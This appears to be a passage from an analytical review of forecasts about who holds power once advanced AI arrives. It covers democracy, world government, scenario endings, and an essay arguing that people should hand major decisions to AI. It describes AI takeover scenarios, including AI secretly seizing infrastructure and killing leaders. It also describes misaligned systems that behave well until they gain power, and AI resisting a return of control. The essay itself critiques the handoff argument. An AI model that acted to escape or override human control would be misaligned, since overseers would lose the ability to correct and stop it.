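The reply about taxes is correct, but it shows only that the government would need the owners of the AI systems. If a thousand people owned all the systems, the government could ignore everyone else. Goldstein and Salib answer that a majority could then vote to tax or expropriate those thousand people, which would be politically easy because there are so few of them.

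That works as long as losing an election still removes a government from office. Today, a president who refused to leave would need many soldiers and officials to cooperate. If machines did their work, the president might need only the people who control the machines. This is the main dispute between the two papers, and tax revenue alone can't settle it.

### Five things that democracy does

Goldstein and Salib defend democracy by asking whether five standard arguments for it would still hold with advanced AI. The last column adds a condition that each argument needs.

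| What democracy does | Goldstein and Salib's verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Improves judgment | Probably weaker | Crowds still know things that machines don't |
| Rewards leaders for providing public goods | Survives | Leaders need broad support to keep power |
| Makes promises to the poor credible | Uncertain | Rulers have something to fear from breaking them |
| Corrects errors | Stronger | Voters notice mistakes while they can still be reversed |
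| Helps people with different values compromise | Stronger | No group can simply impose its will |

AI most weakens the argument from better judgment, which rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, because a sufficiently accurate machine could by itself judge better than the majority. Goldstein and Salib accept that voters will contribute less as predictions improve, although this affects only questions that have a correct answer.

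The argument about public goods comes from selectorate theory, which explains policy by how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a leader of 1,000 people has 1,000 coins to spend. A flood barrier would cost all the money and be worth three coins to each person. A leader who needs 501 supporters could pay them only about two coins each, so building the barrier wins more loyalty. A leader who needs only 50 could pay them 20 coins each and would leave the barrier unbuilt.

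Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this logic to fail, since future leaders will also want to keep power. But AI could change how many supporters a leader needs. If 50 people who control an automated police force are enough to keep a leader in power, that leader has the incentives of an autocrat even if all 1,000 people still vote. Selectorate theory therefore supports Kulveit and colleagues' fear as much as it supports democracy.

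The argument about promises comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Suppose a revolt would bring the poor 10 coins a year for ten years. The rich promise them 20 a year, but would pay only in the one year when a revolt could succeed. The poor can count on only 20 coins from the promise but 100 from a revolt, so they revolt. If the rich give them the vote, the poor can secure 20 coins every year, or 200 in all, and have no reason to revolt.

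Automated surveillance could make revolt hopeless, and the rich would then have no reason to make the offer. Goldstein and Salib reply that new weapons may give rulers more to fear from citizens, and that AI agents with goals of their own may make demands on rulers. Neither reply is very reassuring, because a lone citizen with an engineered virus gives a government a reason to watch everyone rather than to share wealth, and AI agents might bargain only for themselves. Goldstein and Salib also mention a better reply, which is that taking the vote away from people who already have it requires broad consent or a coup. This protects existing democracies but does little for people living under dictators.

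Error correction is the strongest of the five arguments. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing the best policy. This ability becomes more valuable as the future gets harder to predict, and if longer lifespans let dictators stay in power longer. However, an election every four years can't undo a decision that becomes permanent within months. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may need AI systems to tell them whether an AI-run administration is working.

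Compromise may also matter more in a society that includes AI systems and enhanced humans with very different goals. People often compromise because neither side can be sure of winning a fight, so a group with an overwhelming advantage would have less reason to. Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and they see no obvious way for advanced AI in a liberal democracy to produce one.

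### One project far ahead of the rest

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that leads the race to build AI. In one ending, its AI kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the other, the US government merges the leading projects and brings in outside researchers to make the AI safer. According to the summary, the resulting superintelligence obeys a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials, who then have power over humanity's fate. Voters would have elected at most some of the committee's members.

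Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, could become a de facto world government, even if nobody had planned one. The project would decide whom the AGI obeys. If the AGI then improved itself very quickly, the project could automate most of the economy, build an army and disarm other countries before they could respond.

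The argument depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. Rival states could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A private company is less likely to gain control, because its own government could take it over. Goldstein and Salib ask why so many independent groups would accept one dominant institution. In Forethought's version, the institution wouldn't need their acceptance, because by the time they objected they would be too weak to stop it.

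Forethought sees advantages in a project run by a coalition of democratic governments, under rules that members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. Non-member countries would get major benefits and credible assurances that the coalition would respect their sovereignty. Forethought holds these views weakly and presents them as points to weigh if a world government is a real possibility, not as an overall recommendation.

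Each member country would have a fixed share of the votes. Otherwise, a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population with digital citizens, or with artificial wombs and robot carers. The shares would differ between countries, because one vote per country would give each person in about 100 small states at least 100 times the voting power of an American.

A country's voting power may not match its share of the votes. If three countries have 48, 32 and 20 votes and a decision needs more than 50, any two can pass it, so the smallest is pivotal as often as the largest. If three votes move from the second country to the first, the shares become 51, 29 and 20, and the largest country decides everything alone. Negotiations over a few votes could therefore determine who governs the world.

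Forethought acknowledges that fixed shares can also become unfair. If the three countries began with 480, 320 and 200 million people and the smallest grew tenfold, it would have 71% of the people but still only 20% of the votes. The renegotiation would have to deal with this, but the countries that benefited from the old shares would have little reason to give them up.

Forethought is less convincing when it argues against including every country. It says that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This may be a reasonable way to measure the diversity of moral views, but it is a poor measure of legitimacy, because the billions of people left out would have to obey a government in which they had no say.

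The assumption of a single leader already looks doubtful. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, observes in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In its new scenario, OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind. If AI made research 50 times faster, even a one-month lead would be worth about four years of ordinary progress.

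### Companies, treaties and rival blocs

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, considers a wider range of outcomes. CFG's *The future of AI* varies how fast AI improves and whether one actor or many control it. This produces five scenarios with two endings each. Five of the ten endings give particularly clear answers to the question of who decides:

| Ending | Who has power | Why |
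|---|---|---|
| Silicon blackmail | A few American companies | Europe's economy depends on their AI tools |
| Licensed utopia | Treaty countries, voting by supermajority | An escaped AI frightens governments into cooperating |
| Multipolar world | The US, China and the EU | Each bloc fears the others and can't fully verify what they are doing |
| The cognitive revolution | AI systems that regularly consult people | Leaders have learned that the AI is nearly always right |
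| Loss of control | AI systems acting through human leaders | The systems secretly gained control of vital infrastructure |

The cognitive revolution scenario is closest to gradual disempowerment. People keep their leadership posts but mostly approve what AI recommends, and many lose interest in politics. Life is comfortable, and humanity slows progress down to decide what future it wants, an idea related to proposals for a deliberate handoff. In the loss-of-control ending, AI systems assassinate dozens of political and business leaders. Countries hold emergency elections, and the new leaders all push for more robot factories. Elections continue in both a fairly pleasant future and a disastrous one, so their survival would be little evidence of who holds power.

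In Licensed utopia, governments keep control by acting together. Treaty countries review each year how capable an AI system is allowed to be, inspect the companies that build advanced systems, and share the proceeds of a 25% tax. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* also focuses on international rules. For it, 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts from 65 countries assessed 40 possible regulations and five models of global governance. Five authors then wrote scenarios extending to 2035, ranging from failure to success. The scenarios are in peer review. The ratings can show which rules the participants find promising, but not whether rival governments would obey them.

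A treaty could also slow AI down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan in which the US and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", so that the move to superintelligence took perhaps a decade instead of a year. That would give parliaments time to respond and rivals time to catch up. However, the parties would need a way to detect cheating, and in CFG's arms-race scenario the US rejects a proposed pause for lack of one.

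### Institutions that change slowly

Other researchers expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even without a treaty. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes a debate between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated the normal-technology view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of that transformation will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence.

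If Kapoor and colleagues are right that AI will change society slowly, a company that builds a very capable system will still have to wait for customers, courts and ministries to learn to use it. That makes a sudden world government much less likely. Gradual disempowerment would still be possible, because an army that takes thirty years to automate ends up as automated as one that takes three. But slow change would allow time for elections, court cases and new laws, and they want to use that time to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

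### What a scenario can show

A scenario can show how one event might lead to another and where somebody could intervene, but not how likely the whole sequence is. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is only 35%. The number of CFG's scenarios that share an ending doesn't show how likely that ending is either, because CFG chose the scenarios partly for being thought-provoking and different from one another.

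How a scenario is written also affects what it can show. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular first ending. They steered the second toward a good outcome, which they note was harder to reach from such a difficult situation. The ruling committee in that ending is therefore weak evidence about who will govern, but it suggests that, on the scenario's assumptions, solving the technical problem of control could still leave a few people in charge.

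Agreement between scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, though they may all be right. People who read and advise one another are likely to share mistakes, much as similar AI models do. CFG's advisers included Kokotajlo and another author of *AI 2027*, as well as a Forethought researcher.

### How far to trust the dates

The recent forecasting record is a reason to take short timelines for AI capabilities seriously. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

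Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for the same test in 2025, against a result of 40.7%. But forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills.

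This record counts against CFG's Plateau scenario, in which progress has largely stalled by late 2026. It makes the early dates in *AI 2027* harder to dismiss, but provides little evidence about the politics that follow. Anyone can look up a benchmark score, but nobody has scored forecasts of whether governments listen less to citizens who no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues give no date for when that would happen.

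AI forecasters may not fill the gap soon. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to find out how well their skill on ordinary questions carries over to conditional ones, such as whether a government would listen less to its citizens if most of its tax revenue came from AI.

### Early signs

Some developments would make one forecast more plausible than the others within a few years:

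| Development | Forecast it would favour |
|---|---|
| Governments raise more money from AI, and their laws follow public opinion less closely | Gradual disempowerment |
| Wages fall, and elected governments respond by taxing AI and spreading its ownership | Goldstein and Salib's defence of democracy |
| The leading project's advantage grows from weeks to a year, and it keeps its best systems to itself | *AI 2027* and Forethought's world government |
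| AI keeps improving quickly, but companies and ministries take many years to reorganise | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's slow institutions |
| A company gets a law changed by threatening to withdraw its AI | CFG's Silicon blackmail |
| International inspectors refuse a licence to a powerful country's company, and the refusal holds | CFG's Licensed utopia |

Kulveit and colleagues propose some useful measures, such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also suggest tracking the complexity of laws as a rough guide to whether people can understand them. This is a weaker measure, because laws can grow complex without AI. Comparing laws with public opinion could also mislead, because if AI systems shape what voters want, the two could match closely while people have little influence.

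The clearest test of whether Kulveit and colleagues or Goldstein and Salib are right would come when a government with largely automated police and tax offices loses an election. It would be good evidence for Goldstein and Salib if the government left office peacefully, but if it refused, the evidence would come too late to be useful. For an earlier sign, parliaments could track how many people would have to cooperate for a government to carry out an illegal order. They could also set a legal minimum for that number while soldiers and officials can still enforce it.

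## The proposal to hand the largest decisions to AI

Most of these forecasts treat government by AI as something to prevent. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an essay by Bentham's Bulldog that Forethought published in June 2026, argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems. Gradual disempowerment could leave profit-seeking systems in charge without anyone choosing them. Bentham's Bulldog instead wants people to choose systems that reason about morality and revise their values when they meet better arguments.

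### Virtue, intelligence and speed

The case for a handoff has three grounds:

- Virtue: evolution shaped people without regard to morality, whereas developers can aim for AI systems that are as honest and compassionate as possible.
- Intelligence: some future decisions, such as how to divide the resources of space, may be too difficult for people.
- Speed: rapid technological change may require decisions faster than anyone can make them.

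Virtue is the most doubtful of the three. Bentham's Bulldog finds current AI models nicer and more reflective than people, and would prefer the decisions of a more coherent Claude to those of most presidents. But a chatbot has no rivals to defeat and no office to lose, so its sensible advice is weak evidence of how it would use a president's powers.

The argument for AI systems that reflect on morality rests on how bad a moral mistake could be. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and another has 10 trillion with a welfare of 1 each. Totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, rates the second world ten times better. Critical-level theories subtract a fixed level from each person's welfare before adding. If that level is 10, the first world is worth 900 billion and the second is worth minus 90 trillion. A civilisation could therefore fill space with the wrong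 kind of life without making any factual error.

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a good compromise between moral theories would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best future, and that a future nobody steers would achieve less than 10% of the compromise's value. Together, these guesses put the value of the unsteered future below 1% of the best one. Much of the argument depends on these figures, and nobody has a way to measure them.

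### A parliament of moral theories

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if there are no objective moral truths, AI systems should decide as a parliament of moral theories would. Each theory would have seats in proportion to the share of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. In the essay's example, totalists have 50% of the seats and critical-level theorists have 20%. The other 30% go to supporters of a person-affecting view, on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people.

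According to *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested such a parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. It was originally a guide for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Bostrom imagined someone who gives total utilitarianism a 10% chance of being right and egoism a 90% chance. That person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

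The result depends on how the delegates decide. Suppose there are 100 of them, and each theory rates three uses of distant resources from 0 to 100:

| Option | Totalists (50) | Person-affecting view (30) | Critical-level theorists (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: vast numbers of barely happy minds | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B: everything for people who already exist | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| C: fewer but very happy minds, and a large share for existing people | 80 | 80 | 100 |

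In a majority vote between A and C, the delegates tie at 50 each. If the totalists had one more seat, they would win every vote and choose A, but with one fewer they would lose to C by 51 to 49. Nobody could predict to within one percentage point what humanity would believe after ideal reflection, so majority voting would make the outcome close to arbitrary.

Bargaining gives a steadier result. Newberry and Ord suggest that delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If everyone votes for their favourite, the totalists can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 66 points, the person-affecting delegates 46, and the critical-level theorists 32. All three groups do better by agreeing on C. The agreement has to be binding, though, because the totalists could expect 90 points if they voted for A while the others voted for C.

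Newberry and Ord propose secretly choosing the option with the most votes, to avoid an unlucky draw. Imaginary delegates can't discover this, but once the seats represent real people's views, those people will know that the largest group can win without making concessions.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a formula instead of votes. The formula raises each theory's gain from an option to the power of that theory's share, multiplies the results and picks the option with the highest product. In one of the paper's examples, two theories each get 1 from their own favourite, 0 from the other's favourite and 0.7 from a compromise. The formula picks the compromise whenever both shares are between 30% and 70%, whereas a majority vote would pick the favourite of a theory with a 60% share.

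The outcome also depends on which decisions the parliament takes together. In another of their examples, two theories with equal shares face two decisions, and each has far more at stake in a different one. If a coin flip settles each decision separately, both theories average 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. Bargaining over both decisions at once gives each theory its preferred outcome where it has more at stake, and both score 9.

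The formula measures gains relative to what would happen without an agreement, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that for moral theories there is no obvious fact about what that would be. In the table, if A goes ahead when talks fail, the totalists have no reason to accept C. Whoever sets the fallback therefore has much of the power, as is also true when humans can veto a machine's proposals.

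### Whether anyone could check the conditions

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only to AI systems that meet six conditions:

| Condition | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Good behaviour when the system could misbehave, or research that reveals its motives |
| Philosophical ability | Philosophers rate it above the best humans, and it sometimes reaches moral views that people don't hold |
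| Openness to change | Its values respond to new evidence, and it doesn't try to make them permanent |
| Coherence | Its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | It is far more capable than people before it takes most decisions |
| Testing | It has succeeded at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then as an adviser on major decisions |

Coherence and practical intelligence are the easiest to check. Researchers can test coherence by asking a system the same question in many ways, and practical intelligence by using a company's accounts to see how well the company is doing.

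Alignment is harder, because a power-seeking system would have good reason to behave well until it gained power. Bentham's Bulldog replies that methods for understanding AI are improving, and that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. But survival wouldn't prove alignment, since a misaligned system might behave well until it controlled the courts.

Philosophical ability may be even harder to test. Bentham's Bulldog expects the right moral view to look bizarre to people today, so human examiners could mistake an error for a discovery, or the reverse. Philosophers' approval is also weaker evidence when AI systems can already out-argue elite debaters. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1700 and see whether reflection leads it to condemn slavery more firmly than its sources do. Such a result would be useful evidence of moral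 progress, although the test would assume that today's opinions are correct.

An AI system's openness to change makes its alignment harder to check, because it could pass every test and later revise the values it was tested on. Testers would therefore have to assess how it changes its mind as well as what it currently believes.

To guard against companies that build AI to serve themselves, Bentham's Bulldog suggests acting only on plans that leading models from several developers all support. This would help less against unintentional mistakes, because models from different developers often make the same ones.

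### Whether good judgment is enough

The obvious complaint is that a handoff disenfranchises people. Bentham's Bulldog gives four main replies:

- Most future beings may be digital, and people in control might ignore their interests. Giving digital minds political rights would enfranchise them and could itself produce a handoff.
- People could keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AI systems decide about the rest of space.
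- Democracy may be valuable only for its results. Citizens already leave decisions to representatives, and children can't vote.
- Better decisions could benefit billions of digital beings for every person who loses influence.

The reply about political rights conflicts with the six conditions, because digital minds would get the vote for having interests, not for being wise. An electorate of AI companions and game characters might have a strong claim to vote without meeting any of the conditions.

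Dividing up space is more attractive, because most people care far more about Earth than about distant galaxies. But people would have to trust neighbours much more powerful than themselves to keep the bargain. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that the best use of those galaxies might horrify most people.

The comparison with representatives and children leaves out that voters can dismiss their representatives and that children grow up. The argument from numbers would also justify a coup by any group with good enough values. It will persuade those who judge governments only by results, but it does little to show what entitles the AI to rule.

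The dispute is sharpest over advice that people reject. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI advisers aren't enough, because people would probably ignore them on subjects such as wild animal suffering. A handoff would therefore make the most difference where people have heard the AI's reasons and still reject its advice.

Goldstein and Salib see two possibilities in such a case. Forcing society to obey the AI would be illiberal. The liberal alternative is to let it propose policies and defend them in public without any special power, though they doubt that this would have much effect. People could also consent in advance to being overruled, as they do when they accept a constitutional court. But they can amend a constitution they come to regret, so consent to a handoff is much more convincing if they can also end it.

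### Taking power back

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that human control is any safer in this respect, because people have also kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods. The essay recommends that an early handoff include a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, for restoring human control.

However, handing over power is harder to reverse than keeping it, because people would need the AI's cooperation, or some means of forcing it, to get the power back. According to the essay, a full handoff would require giving AI systems control of the legal system, so an AI that people wanted to remove would administer its own removal. A well-meaning AI would probably step down, but people would have the least need to remove such an AI. A stronger safeguard would be a handoff that expires unless people renew it, with people still running enough of the courts, police and power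 supply to enforce the deadline.

Waiting to test the AI is another way to reduce the risk. Suppose a sound AI government is worth 100 points, an unsound one 0 and human government 40. If there is an 80% chance that the AI is sound, handing over power now is worth 80 points on average. If people first run tests that catch every unsound system, and keep human government if the AI fails, the average rises to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. Waiting is worthwhile unless the delay does more than 8 points of harm. If the tests catch only half of the unsound systems, the average is 84 and the limit falls to 4 points.

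The argument from speed is that delay could cause great losses. Bentham's Bulldog is mainly concerned with whether to hand over power, not when, but worries that short-term efforts to prevent a handoff could make it less likely ever to happen.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

The philosopher William MacAskill would leave open who should finally decide, and what they should aim for. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* sets out MacAskill's idea of viatopia, a state of society on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Just as a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still get a good education, a society could reduce the risk of catastrophe, avoid war, keep many futures possible and help better arguments win without knowing what to aim for in the end.

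MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with designing a perfect society, which has a bad record, and with solving problems one at a time, which gives little guidance on whether to speed up AI or slow it down. One version of viatopia is the long reflection, a period in which society is safe from disaster and debates what a good life is. In 2022 MacAskill thought it could be worth spending many centuries on this before taking irreversible steps. The later essay adds that superintelligence might greatly shorten it.

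Goldstein and Salib object that both ideas could become illiberal in practice. MacAskill formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group with good morals could seize power, with a 20% chance of reaching 50% and an 80% chance of achieving nothing, while keeping markets and democracy would certainly achieve 45%. The coup is worth only 10% on average, but only the coup could produce a viatopia.

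This is a good reason not to treat the threshold as a goal in itself, but it doesn't refute the broader idea. Someone who compares average results would choose democracy, by 45% to 10%. MacAskill's definition also allows the view that a future reached through a dictator's seizure of power could never count as near-best.

Goldstein and Salib's objection to the long reflection is stronger. They argue that a society could hardly spend two centuries preparing for radical change unless it first blocked even modest growth. An economy growing 3% a year would be more than 350 times larger after 200 years. They also ask whether the society would have to ban space settlement and AI development. If the long reflection just means continuing to debate values in a free society, they think it is already under way.

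A defender could make the ban much less intrusive by limiting it to irreversible acts, such as claiming other star systems, and letting the economy grow. But one country could break the ban by launching a single spacecraft, so someone would need the power to stop any country from doing so, and that power might itself become permanent.

Goldstein and Salib also reject the assumption that a good future needs decision-makers who aim at the good, since markets can serve people's preferences even when everyone in them is selfish. This is a serious challenge to Bentham's Bulldog, who expects most of the future's potential value to be lost because people's moral motivation is weak. But wild animals can't buy anything, and neither could digital minds without property, so markets serve them only if someone else cares about them.

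### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has chosen nearly the opposite principle. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for the models it builds in-house (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft should guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around its rules.

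Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The test of the tie-breaking rule on medical images supports this comparison for accuracy, but accuracy doesn't reflect that some mistakes are much worse than others.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 major decisions, of which 10 are bad, and people block half of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones. They stop 5 bad decisions and 99 good ones. The veto is still worthwhile if the harm from a bad decision is more than about 20 times the benefit of a good one. That may well be true of decisions that could end civilisation, though it is hardly true of chess moves.

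The two positions are compatible for now, because Bentham's Bulldog also wants people to decide in consultation with AI until the six conditions hold, but they differ over what comes later. In a 2025 article carried by interest.co.nz, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that superintelligence must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". A declaration from the Future of Life Institute is slightly more permissive: it lets people choose whether to delegate decisions, but requires that they remain able to override AI systems.

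Keeping AI under human control also leaves open which humans control it. An AI system that always obeys could help its owner seize power, whereas one with its own moral commitments might refuse. Microsoft held a public consultation on the draft, but that alone doesn't give the public control over the company's models.

### What each side would have to show

| Position | What its supporters would have to show |
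|---|---|
| Handoff | Tests can distinguish moral insight from persuasive error, and AI systems give up power when people ask |
| Viatopia and the long reflection | Governments can prevent irreversible acts without creating an authority that nobody can remove |
| Goldstein and Salib's liberalism | Markets and elections will protect beings that have neither money nor votes before the harm becomes permanent |
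| Permanent human control | People can understand and stop systems much faster than themselves, and those giving the orders remain answerable to everyone else |

Small trials could provide some of this evidence. For example, a city could plan to let an AI system run its bus network for five years, then take back control after two, while the system was predicting better results if it stayed. Resistance from the system would be strong evidence against a handoff, but cooperation would be only weak evidence in favour, because a system that wanted to govern a country would have little reason to resist losing control of a bus network.
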